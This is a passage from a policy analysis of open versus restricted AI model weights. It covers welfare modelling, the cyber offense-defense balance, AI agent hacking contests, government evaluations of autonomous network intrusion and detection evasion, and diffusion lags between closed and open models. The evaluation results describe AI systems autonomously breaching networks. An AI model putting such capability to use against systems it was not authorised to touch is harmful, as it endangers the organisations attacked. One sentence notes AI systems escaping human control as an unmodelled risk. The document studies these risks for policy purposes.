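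In April 2026, Anthropic tried a defender-first window in practice by giving about 50 partners access to Mythos Preview before any public release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by May 22 the company had told the maintainers of open-source software about 530 serious flaws, and the maintainers had patched 75 of them. Finding flaws had become easy, but people still had to check them and write patches, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. By November, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Anthropic's public record listed 37,966 findings and 217 fixes.

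These figures don't cover everything the project fixed. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) points out that outsiders can see only the open-source part, while partners such as Microsoft and Cisco patch their own products quietly. Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser while testing the model. Organizations that control their own code seem to deploy protection much faster than volunteers, so a window long enough for Mozilla may be far too short for volunteers. Commey's single deployment rate doesn't capture this difference.

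Developers can also delay publishing a model's weights to leave time for testing. Tse and colleagues describe how security partners tested the Chinese model GLM-5.3 under controlled conditions before others got access. The developer published the full weights only after completing safety evaluations.

### Two thousand imaginary worlds

Because nobody knows the true values of the inputs, Commey compared the four policies under 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, spread evenly over chosen ranges. Safeguarded open weights were best in 43.6% of the combinations, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%.

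These percentages measure the share of combinations within the chosen ranges that each policy wins. They are not probabilities, because nobody knows how likely each combination is. They also depend on how wide those ranges are. Controlled access won 7.7% of the combinations when Commey narrowed the ranges and 32.3% when Commey widened them, because the wider ranges include more extreme cases, such as severe misuse by opportunists, where controlled access does well.

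Safeguarded open weights were the best policy most often under all three sets of ranges. With the widest ranges, they were best 33.4% of the time, just ahead of controlled access at 32.3%. In the baseline, the best policy was a defender-first window of 1.72 years. Commey allowed windows of up to two years and warns against treating a result so close to that limit as a recommendation.

### Which inputs research could settle

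Researchers could, at least in principle, measure some of the inputs to these formal models, such as how quickly each group finds substitutes, how quickly defenders deploy protection, and how much legitimate work safeguards block. In July 2026, for example, the AI company Hugging Face was investigating a break-in when commercial AI models refused to analyze the attacker's commands. It finished the work with an open-weight model on its own computers. Measuring how often this happens would require a study of many investigations.

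Other inputs are value judgments, such as the discount rate and the weight a person gives to a permanent loss. At Commey's discount rate of 0.35, a harm ten years away counts for 3% of the same harm today. That might make sense if the AI model will soon be obsolete, which is a factual question, but few people would defend it as a view of how much future people matter. Commey used the same rate in all 2,048 combinations, so the results don't show how much they depend on it.

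The discount rate can determine whether control or release is better. Suppose a hostile state already has a substitute, so control no longer delays it. Release would bring benefits worth 0.1 a year forever but cause a single permanent loss worth 0.38, Commey's baseline figure for safeguarded weights. At a discount rate of 0.35, the benefits add up to 0.29, so control is better. At a rate of 0.05, they add up to 2, so release is better. Someone who uses the lower rate might also put a higher figure on the permanent loss, but they could not determine that figure by studying hackers.

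Several of the most important inputs to these formal models mix facts and values. One is the benefit of open access, which includes privacy, competition and local control. Researchers can count the hospitals that would run an open model on their own computers, but people can still disagree about what the extra privacy is worth. The facts are also uncertain. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) shows that a law requiring openness could lead a dominant developer to raise its prices, which might leave society worse off.

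The table gives the share of combinations in which controlled access was best, in the lowest and highest quarters of an input's range.

| Input | Kind | Lowest quarter | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast adversaries find substitutes, relative to defenders | Rate | 25.3% | 12.9% |
| Harm from opportunists | Mixture | 2.5% | 38.2% |
| Benefits of wider access | Mixture | 31.5% | 6.5% |
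| Lasting losses that control itself could cause | Mixture | 25.8% | 12.7% |

In Commey's model, the losses caused by controlling access, which might come from political capture or from a single failure that affects everyone, matter about as much as how fast adversaries find substitutes. The benefits of access matter more. Measuring the speed of substitution would therefore be useful but probably wouldn't end the dispute. In the baseline, safeguarded open weights produce 0.347 more units of welfare than controlled access. If someone accepts all of Commey's other figures but thinks wider access is worth half as much, controlled access comes out slightly ahead.

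The speed of substitution could still be decisive for some people. In the earlier example, where release had other advantages worth 40, evidence that sophisticated adversaries usually need three years to obtain a substitute should move a supporter of release toward control, while evidence that they need six months should move a supporter of control toward release. The UK's AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cybersecurity tests, but Commey cautions that this lag isn't the same as the time adversaries need. For instance, anyone can download the Chinese model Kimi K3, but its developer recommends running it on at least 64 specialized chips.

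### What the sum leaves out

Commey assumes that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently. But a foreign company that publishes a powerful AI model gives both a substitute at once, which would shrink any advantage that restriction had given adversaries. Commey's three groups don't include AI systems that escape human control, so anyone who fears those most would have to add that danger as a permanent loss. Because Commey compares policies by expected welfare, a person who gives extra weight to the worst outcomes could accept every input and still choose a different policy.

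Surveillance, censorship and arbitrary refusals count only as part of the benefits or permanent losses of controlled access, and there is no separate term for domination as a wrong in itself. Domination could be added as a yearly loss, as Ada did for living under uncontrolled power. If controlled access led by 0.1, for example, a yearly loss of more than 0.035 would reverse the result, since 0.035 divided by the discount rate is 0.1. But someone who treats non-domination as a limit on what we may do to people, as Forst suggests, would reject this calculation however large or small the loss.

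Commey also imagines a "social planner" who chooses the policy for everyone, without addressing who should have that power. Kapoor and colleagues say one benefit of open models is that they let more people decide what an AI model may do, whereas the developer of a closed model decides alone. Konwinski's complaint against Anthropic was that it decided alone.

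## Experiments and field data on whether AI favors attackers or defenders

The companies behind the open-weights letter think defenders need broad access to capable AI models, while Amodei thinks such access could help attackers more than defenders. Evidence can do more to settle this dispute than most others, and researchers and security agencies had gathered a good deal by late 2026. Nearly all of it is about hacking, which is common enough to produce statistics and which researchers can safely stage on test networks.

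### Why there is no single balance

The offense-defense balance is, roughly, how easy it is to attack compared with defending. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, say it is sometimes better to speak of "an" offense-defense balance than "the" balance, because the balance depends on who is fighting, by what means, and what the attacker wants. A tool that helps someone steal a company's files may be useless for shutting down a power station. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) says that writers on hacking use the term to mean different things, such as how much each side spends, how much damage attacks do, and how difficult the work is.

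A common definition of the offense-defense balance is the ratio of what an attacker must spend to win to what the defender has spent. If an attacker needs $3 million of forces to beat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3:1. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that this assumes the ratio stays the same when both sides spend more, which it often doesn't. For example, a wall along half a border is little use because an army can go around it, so doubling the wall's length makes it much more than twice as effective.

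They apply the same idea to zero-days, which are software flaws that the software's makers and users don't yet know about. Suppose a system has *N* flaws, of which the attacker finds *A* at random and the defender finds *D*. The attacker can use only the ones the defender missed, so on average

usable flaws = *A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker has 9 usable ones. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. But if each finds 90, the attacker has 9 again, and if each finds all 100, the attacker has none. Better tools on both sides therefore help the attacker at first and the defender later, and Garfinkel and Dafoe expect AI tools that find flaws to follow this pattern, all else equal. Defenders would do better than in this example if both sides' tools tended to find the same flaws, and worse if programmers added new flaws faster than anyone found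 the old ones.

The formula also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it. If defenders fix only a tenth of the flaws they find, and both sides find 90 out of 100, the defender fixes 9 and the attacker has about 82 usable flaws, not the 9 given by the formula. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), on organizations slow to adopt new defenses, makes the similar point that greater investment favors defenders only if they actually invest. The same AI model could therefore make a large bank safer and a small hospital less safe.

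The relative speed of attackers and defenders also matters. Suppose an intruder must get past ten defenses and has a 50% chance of passing each one before somebody notices. About 1 attempt in 1,000 succeeds. If faster tools raise the chance at each defense to 60%, about 1 in 165 succeeds. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) reaches a similar result with a fuller model, in which a small change in the two sides' relative speed has the same effect as an exponential change in the number of attacks. The paper doesn't predict which side AI will speed up more. Defenders can add delays, for example by requiring a person to approve risky actions, and attackers often move slowly to avoid setting off alarms.

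*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* questions whether working out which side is ahead is useful, since the goal is to help defenders either way. That is reasonable advice for a security engineer, but a government deciding whether to let a company publish a powerful model needs some idea of whether publication would make things better or worse.

### A contest between AI agents

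*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, October 2025) reported 23 matches between teams of AI agents on Hack The Box, a platform where people practice hacking. In each match, two teams received identical computers with security flaws. Each team had one agent to break into the other team's computer and another to protect its own. All the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The matches lasted 15 minutes, and a team lost points if its services stopped working.

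The defending agents fixed at least one flaw in 54.3% of cases, while the attacking agents got in 28.3% of the time. If the true rates were equal, a difference this large would come up only about 2% of the time. But the defenders' success rate fell to 23.9% when they also had to keep every service running, and to 15.2% when they had to keep intruders out as well. Neither of these lower rates was significantly different from the attackers' 28.3%.

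The choice of what counts as success changes the result completely:

| What counts as success | Teams out of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Defense: nobody got in | 33 | 71.7% |
| Defense: fixed at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defense: fixed a flaw and kept all services running | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defense: fixed a flaw, kept all services running and nobody got in | 7 | 15.2% |
| Attack: got in | 13 | 28.3% |
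| Attack: captured a user's secret file | 6 | 13.0% |
| Attack: captured the administrator's secret file | 1 | 2.2% |

The attackers often failed without the defenders stopping them, so the first row is not clear evidence that defenders won easily. In six matches, neither team fixed a flaw and neither got in. Someone could also compare the strictest standard for defense with the loosest one for attack and argue that the attackers won.

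The right standard for a successful defense depends partly on what people want to protect. A hospital may accept some risk of a break-in to keep its patient records available, while an intelligence agency may prefer to shut a system down than take that risk. Like "dangerous capability", "successful defense" needs a definition before anyone can measure it, and people can reasonably define it differently.

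Balassone and colleagues describe the stricter results as near-parity, but 46 results are too few to establish that. Under the standard that requires running services, the true difference could plausibly be anything from 14 percentage points in the defenders' favor to 22 in the attackers' favor. People also sometimes had to redirect the agents. The lead author works for Alias Robotics, which makes the software the agents ran on, so it would be good for an independent team to repeat the contest with newer models.

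Defenders in the contest could also install a fix at once, whereas real organizations often take weeks or months to test and install one, a delay that probably helps attackers. Balassone and colleagues suggest adding such delays to future contests.

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that AI agents don't have to be good hackers to be useful to criminals, who can afford many failed attempts. Suppose an automated attempt costs $5 and works once in 500 tries, and each success earns $10,000. The attacker then spends an average of $2,500 per success and makes a profit of $7,500. A human expert who cost $5,000 per attempt would need to succeed more than half the time to make any profit. Zhuo and colleagues expect AI to expose the many obscure, badly maintained systems that skilled hackers used to ignore. They support this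 with an argument rather than measurements, but if they are right, the cost of an attempt matters more than its chance of success.

### How fast hacking skills are improving

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures a model's hacking ability by its time horizon. This is how long a human expert would take to do the tasks that the model can complete with a given reliability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete 80% of hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

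In November 2025, AISI estimated that this time horizon was doubling every 8 months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, or almost a sixfold increase each year. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did better than either trend predicted. The research firm Lyptus, which used a similar method with ten security experts, found that the time horizon had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

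These estimates are rough. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert guesses for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and the newest models solve nearly all of them, so AISI can no longer measure how far their abilities extend. It also limits how much text a model may process in each task, which makes the models look weaker than they are. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, models got further into simulated attacks as researchers gave them more computing power, with no sign of leveling off.

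AISI also tests models on simulated company networks. The early networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results for a much better protected network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

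Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that Zero Energy, unlike a real company, had no security team to notice and respond to an attack, no cloud systems and no real users. The test therefore showed that a model could find its way through a well-built network, but not that it could avoid getting caught. A setup error also gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended, and AISI had turned off the safeguards that OpenAI uses in public versions.

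In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the company Irregular reports that the model scored 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 52% on evading detection, up from 51%. It also failed to break into any fully hardened target. If evasion really is improving more slowly, companies that watch their networks closely may keep an advantage for some time, though a single comparison between two models is weak evidence for that.

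All these tests measure attacking skill, but defenders can use much of the same skill to find their own flaws first. When AISI tried several frontier models on its own systems, each found something worth fixing. A doubling time of 4.7 months therefore measures how quickly a tool that both sides can use is improving, but not which side gains more.

### Attacks and patches in autumn 2026

Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in September that AI would help attackers more because defenders can't yet use it as freely. One possible reason comes from Balassone's contest, where the defending agents often broke a service by changing settings that had nothing wrong with them. Such mistakes do much less harm to an attacker. But Martin (2026) noted in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing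 fixes at record rates since June, and that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks.

The NCSC's annual report described a similar situation on November 3. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the maintainers of Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core in one month. Large technology companies were fixing hundreds in a single update. Experts had still not observed a matching rise in exploitation, but Richard Horne, the agency's chief executive, warned that an unprecedented rise in incidents could come within months. He worried that attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated flaws on a much larger scale, though he didn't think AI had invented new kinds of attack.

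Three weeks later, the agency said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. This doesn't necessarily contradict the annual report, because victims often discover and report attacks late, and attackers can do more damage with old flaws without exploiting many of the newly discovered ones. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that none of the weaknesses exploited were new. Attackers were combining hacking software designed for security testers with either cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones.

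Resold access matters for the debate over centralization because keeping weights private would not prevent it. The NCSC didn't say what share of attacks relied on resold access and what share on open-weight models. AISI found that the best open-weight models are only months behind closed ones on hacking tasks, so attackers who lose resold access to a closed model may soon have an open-weight model that is as capable.

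Record numbers of fixes don't necessarily make people safer. A fix protects only the customers who install it, and attackers can study it to learn how to break into the computers of those who haven't. Other flaws stay unfixed long after someone has found them. During Anthropic's Project Glasswing, open-source maintainers fell so far behind that some asked the company to slow down. AI seems to speed up finding flaws more than fixing them, at least when volunteers do the fixing.

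### Better measures than counting attacks or flaws

A rise in attacks doesn't by itself show that attackers are gaining. Suppose hackers used to make 1,000 attempts a year at $1,000 each, and a tenth succeeded, costing victims $50,000 each time. They spent $1 million and caused $5 million in losses. With AI, they make 10,000 attempts at $50 each, but only 1 in 200 succeeds. They now spend $500,000 and cause $2.5 million in losses. Attacks have risen tenfold, but losses have halved, and attackers still cause $5 in losses for every dollar they spend.

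Counts of flaws are even harder to interpret. A flaw enters the records when someone reports it, often to get it fixed. The total goes up when defenders search harder, even if the software is getting safer. It would stay low if only attackers were searching, since they have no reason to report what they find.

Loss per dollar of attacker spending would be a better measure. If researchers also recorded what defenders spend, it would be close to what Garfinkel and Dafoe mean by the offense-defense balance. In the Zero Energy result, the median computing cost of breaking into the network was $168, which is part of what an attacker would spend. Insurers and police forces have some data on losses, but researchers would have to estimate criminals' budgets from the prices of computing and hacking services.

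Researchers could also measure how long it takes, after a flaw is discovered, for attackers to exploit it and for most users to install a fix, then compare the two times. They should report these separately for large companies and small organizations, since an average could hide that only one group is getting safer. This comparison may be the most practical measure, because security firms already track many of the dates it requires.

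Neither measure would isolate the effect of wider access. Attackers could gain from AI even under a strict policy if they can buy stolen access to closed models. Researchers would need to compare losses before and after the release of a capable open-weight model and find out which models the attackers and defenders had used. Some value judgments would still remain, such as how to compare a stolen credit card number with a hospital forced to turn patients away.

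### Why biology needs separate treatment

Results about hacking may not carry over to biological weapons. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but protecting people against a new virus requires developing, testing and manufacturing a vaccine, and then getting enough people to take it. AI might speed up development without doing much for the other steps.

A better AI model may also help defenders less in biology than in hacking. In hacking, a defender with a better model can often find and fix the same flaws an attacker would find. But as *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out, even a very capable model for predicting protein shapes might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. If so, giving scientists early access to the best models would not make it safe to publish the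 weaker ones.

Defenders eventually win in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model because the number of flaws is limited and they can fix each one permanently. Human bodies have no such fix for every possible virus. Measures that work against many viruses, such as air filters in buildings, could come closer to a permanent fix, but someone would have to install them widely before an attack.

There is also much less evidence about biological attacks than about cyberattacks. Thousands of cyberattacks happen every month, while serious biological attacks are so rare that a long period without one is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If ten years pass without an attack, the yearly chance could still have been as high as 26%, because at that rate there is a 5% probability of ten years without one. Data from before AI could help with such attacks are even less useful for estimating the current risk.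 Waiting for examples, as Zuckerberg suggests, would therefore give a reliable answer only after several attacks or a very long time. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma", because governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait may leave people unprotected.

Researchers can still measure parts of the problem. They can run harmless laboratory trials that compare novices who use an AI model with novices who don't, and they can time how long it takes to protect most of a population after a new virus is identified.

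### Results that should change people's minds

For now, the evidence suggests that AI helps hackers more than defenders, at least where victims are slow to install fixes. That should make opponents of restricted access somewhat less confident. It shouldn't completely change their minds, because attackers are also using stolen access to closed models, and because Garfinkel and Dafoe's model predicts that better tools will help attackers at first and defenders later. People who agree that attackers are ahead in 2026 could still disagree about whether that will last.

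The table lists results that would be stronger evidence. Here "restriction" means keeping the weights of capable models private, either by the developer's choice or through licensing.

| Measurement | Should move a supporter of restriction toward openness | Should move an opponent toward restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per dollar of attacker spending after a capable open-weight release | Steady or falling, even for small organizations | Rising, even for organizations that use the same model for defense |
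| Time to an attack compared with time to an installed fix | Most users install the fix first | The attack usually comes first, and the gap is growing |
| New contests in which defenders must keep services running and can detect intruders | Defenders clearly ahead | Attackers clearly ahead |
| Models used in real attacks | Mostly closed models, through stolen or resold access | Mostly open-weight models, by people who had no good substitute |
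| Novices' results in laboratory trials with safeguards removed | No measurable help from the model | Much better results with the model, while vaccines still take many months |

The first four results concern hacking, so someone who mainly fears pandemics could accept them all and still want to restrict models with dangerous biological skills. Likewise, evidence that models help novices in the laboratory would give an opponent of restrictions no reason to restrict a model that is good at hacking but weak in biology.

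Results that strongly favored attackers would be a reason to keep dangerous weights private. They would be a poor argument for merging all frontier development into a single project, because several licensed developers could also keep weights private if each guarded its own well.

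## Measurements of how fast frontier capabilities spread

Keeping a model's weights private holds attackers back only until they can download an equally capable model. The diffusion lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its appearance in an open-weight or rival model. Researchers measured this lag several times in 2026 and got results ranging from about two to seven months.

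### Computing the lag

Researchers measure an open-weight model's lag as the time between its release and that of the earliest closed model that scored at least as well on the same test.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag between closed and open-weight models with a general index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. The first closed model to reach that level was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released on September 1. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, 64 days later.

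Raschka also gives a figure of 93 days for the same two models, which is Fable 5.1's age on December 3, when K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model. The 64-day figure measures how long the capability took to become downloadable, and the 93-day figure measures how old the best downloadable capability was on that date. The second figure grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. If such models came out every three months, each two months behind, it would rise from two months to five and then fall back to two.

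A third figure is 52 days, the time from Fable 5.1's release to October 23, when Moonshot began selling access to K3.1 Pro. This figure is better for measuring how quickly Anthropic's rivals catch up, while the 64-day figure is better for assessing concerns about downloads.

A lag measured from a single pair of models can be unreliable. Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6 on the general index of Epoch AI, a research group. Gemini 3 Pro had scored higher five months earlier, so the lag was five months. If K2.6 had scored two points lower, it would have matched GPT-5, and the lag would have been more than eight months. The margin of error on K2.6's score is wider than two points, so an average over many models is more reliable. Epoch AI's average lag for the first five months of 2026 was four months.

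### Why the measurements differ

The measured lag depends most on the choice of test. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in hacking, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. The two ends of the newer range come from different kinds of task. On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model from nearly seven months earlier.

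AISI treats the long attack as weaker evidence because it has few tests of that kind. It also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks the hacking skill for the next step or can't keep a long plan going.

Estimates of GLM-5.2's lag in general ability also differ. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used another Artificial Analysis index and found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) ran its own tests and judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

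The difference between general ability and hacking was much larger for Moonshot's Kimi K3. Raschka found it 95 days behind in general ability when its weights came out in July. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it far behind the best closed models at exploiting 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and K3 never did. In the 32-step attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 finished the attack once in ten attempts, so it could probably break into a small, badly defended network by itself.

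Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a lag of six to seven months on the group's cyber index in October, when GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model. This lag is longer than the one AISI found for short tasks, perhaps partly because two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made a large jump in April. AISI had warned that its July figures didn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat that jump.

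Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) arrived at a lag of about 4.4 months in a different way, by fitting trends to time horizons measured by METR, an organization that tests AI models. The time horizon of closed models was doubling every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means they could do tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models could. The time horizon of open-weight models was doubling every 3.9 months, so they would catch up in about 11 months if both trends continued.

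That forecast is probably too simple. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that the gap moves in cycles. A leading company jumps ahead with a new method, then its competitors work out what it did and close the gap. They found that open-weight models have taken half as long to catch up in each new era as in the one before, but the measured lag is much longer just after a jump than just before the next one.

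All these figures rely on public release dates. As Raschka points out, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If Anthropic had used Fable 5.1 internally for three months before releasing it, K3.1 Pro would have been five months behind Anthropic instead of two. This matters most to people who fear concentrated power, because only the company can use a model before its release.

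The lag also doesn't measure the cost of running a model. In AISI's tests, a full-length attempt at the long attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro didn't get as far, but on short tasks that it and Claude Opus 4.5 both solved every time, it cost 28 cents per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. A criminal who can tolerate many failures might prefer the weaker model. These are the developers' advertised prices, though, and people who want to avoid all monitoring have to find their own hardware. Mozilla reports that in September the best model that fit on one server scored 10 points below the top score on Artificial Analysis's index, and the best that fit on a single chip scored 23 points below it.

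### What makes the lag short

Distillation is the most disputed cause. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accept distillation as a legitimate technique in general. But they accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of breaking American companies' terms of use to do it on a huge scale, often through resellers that hide who the customer is. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and say it makes development much faster and cheaper.

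According to the agencies, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on answers from Claude Fable 5. If so, copying can be very quick, since K3 came out about five weeks after Fable 5. But the advisory has at least one error, because it lists Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out at the end of September 2025, among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain why K3 was so much further behind in hacking. The public versions of the American models have safeguards against hacking requests, which would leave fewer good answers to copy.

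The agencies advise American companies to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation. Anthropic's abandoned policy was similar, so Konwinski's complaint about companies secretly deciding who gets a worse answer would also apply to this way of slowing diffusion.

Chinese developers also improve their models through their own work. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.AI as saying that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains came from further training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* similarly credits much more trial-and-error training across hundreds of fields. Neither statement rules out distillation, because further training can include answers copied from other models. How much distillation and the developers' own work each contribute is an important factual question, because American companies can make copying harder but can't prevent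 independent improvements.

Stealing weights would be faster than either, because a thief would get the whole model at once, perhaps before its developer had released it. If the thief kept it secret, the capability would have spread without changing any measured lag. The three agencies accuse the six companies of copying answers, not of stealing weights.

Falling costs bring existing capabilities to more people. Mozilla found that the price of using a model as good as GPT-4 fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or roughly threefold a year. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models that can run on consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year.

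Developers may eventually be able to train models without a large data center. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes distributed training, where one organization uses several data centers, from decentralized training, where many people contribute chips and nobody is in charge. New methods can cut communication between machines by a factor of up to 500, so ordinary internet connections may be fast enough. By 2025, startups had used chips on different continents to train models with about 10 billion parameters, compared with nearly 3 trillion for Kimi K3. These models performed worse than others of their size.

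Kryś and colleagues expect the largest companies to stay ahead, because they can adopt the same methods and have far more chips. Decentralized training therefore probably explains little of the current lag. If it improved, it would make control much harder, since there might be no operator to license or shut down. A developer could also split a training run among several cloud providers to hide that it exceeded a legal threshold, such as the EU's 10^25 operations.

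### Holding back one capability

Dangerous skills don't have to spread as fast as general ability. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training before publishing its weights. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, while a version trained with that material solved 90.5%. The released model scored 65.7% on a coding test, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%.

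The cuts had a limited effect. Kimi K3 had solved only 33.3% of the hacking tasks, so the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over it. This may be because a model that learns to write software well also learns much of what it needs to hack software. Z.AI called GLM-5.3's hacking skills "emergent", which suggests they also came from more general training. Removing material might work better for biological weapons, since a model can be excellent at coding while knowing little about virology.

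Moonshot's restraint also did little to limit what attackers could get, because DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. A developer can keep a capability from attackers only if other developers withhold it too. People who download K3.1 Pro can also try to restore the missing skills by training it further.

### Opposite conclusions from the same lag

Some people conclude from a short lag that restricting models is futile, because everyone will soon have the capability anyway. Others conclude that restrictions must cover more developers and start sooner, but neither conclusion follows from the lag alone.

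| Conclusion from a short lag | Further premise | Fact or value |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction is futile | No practical policy could make the lag much longer | Fact |
| Restriction is futile | A few months' delay is worth less than it costs | Both: what defenders do with the time is a fact, the worth of lost access is a value |
| Restriction must reach further and start sooner | Wider rules would bind the developers who are closing the gap | Fact |
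| Restriction must reach further and start sooner | Preventing the harm justifies giving regulators more power | Value, once people agree on how much harm the rules would prevent |

The current lag is weak evidence for the first premise, because it arose while publishing weights was legal and, if the agencies are right, distillation was widespread. Stricter rules could lengthen it. The premise about wider rules is also doubtful. An American licensing law wouldn't bind Moonshot, Z.AI or DeepSeek, so restricting them would require an agreement with China or some way to deny them chips and model outputs to copy. Even in the United States, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models doesn't cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

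A short lag doesn't by itself make restriction a mistake. Suppose that, for as long as the lag lasts, restricting a model prevents 3 units of harm a month and causes 2 through lost access. Restriction then has a net benefit of 1 unit a month, whether the lag is two months or ten. The length of the lag is decisive only if restriction also causes harm that doesn't grow with the lag, such as by creating an agency whose powers will outlast the emergency. If the lag is five months, someone who counts that harm as 3 units should support restriction and someone who counts it as 8 should oppose it, even if they agree on the lag and every monthly figure.

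People who fear concentrated power may find a short lag reassuring, but how far ahead a company is also depends on how fast AI is improving. At the pace in Mozilla's data, a company with a 4.4-month lead has models that can do tasks 1.74 times as long as its competitors' can. If time horizons doubled every month, the same lead would let its models do tasks 21 times as long. A government or company might be able to do a great deal with that advantage before anyone caught up.

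### Readings that should move each side

A serious effort to stop distillation would be the most informative test. If the lag then rose from three months to a year and stayed there through several releases, people who think control is futile should become less confident. If the lag hardly changed, supporters of restricted access should doubt that closed developers can slow diffusion by restricting the use of their models' outputs.

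Measuring the lag separately for each dangerous skill would be more useful than another general index. Suppose most open-weight developers copied Moonshot, and their models fell years behind the frontier in hacking and biology but stayed close in everything else. Supporters of restriction should then be more willing to accept open release, provided that outside teams had tried to retrain the missing skills and failed. If a small team could restore those skills in a week, opponents of restriction should stop relying on Moonshot's method.

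If defenders need much more time than the lag gives them, supporters of restriction would have to show that they could lengthen the lag. A frontier-level model trained by volunteers without any large data center would be strong evidence against this.

People who oppose centralization because it might concentrate power should watch the size of the leader's advantage as well as how many months competitors lag behind. If the advantage keeps growing while the lag stays at three or four months, they have less reason to trust competitors to keep the leader in check.

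## Economic studies of whether competition raises or lowers safety spending

Competing developers may stop a leader from becoming dominant, but they may also push one another to spend less on safety. Supporters of centralization often treat this second effect as obvious, while others expect competition to improve safety because a careless company can lose customers to a careful one. Economists have found examples of both effects on safety.

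### Safety as a kind of quality

Economists often treat safety as one aspect of a product's quality. In 1975, Spence showed that a monopolist may supply too much quality or too little, because its price depends on what quality is worth to the customers closest to leaving. For society, whether the quality is worth its cost depends on its value to the average customer, which can't be inferred from the price.

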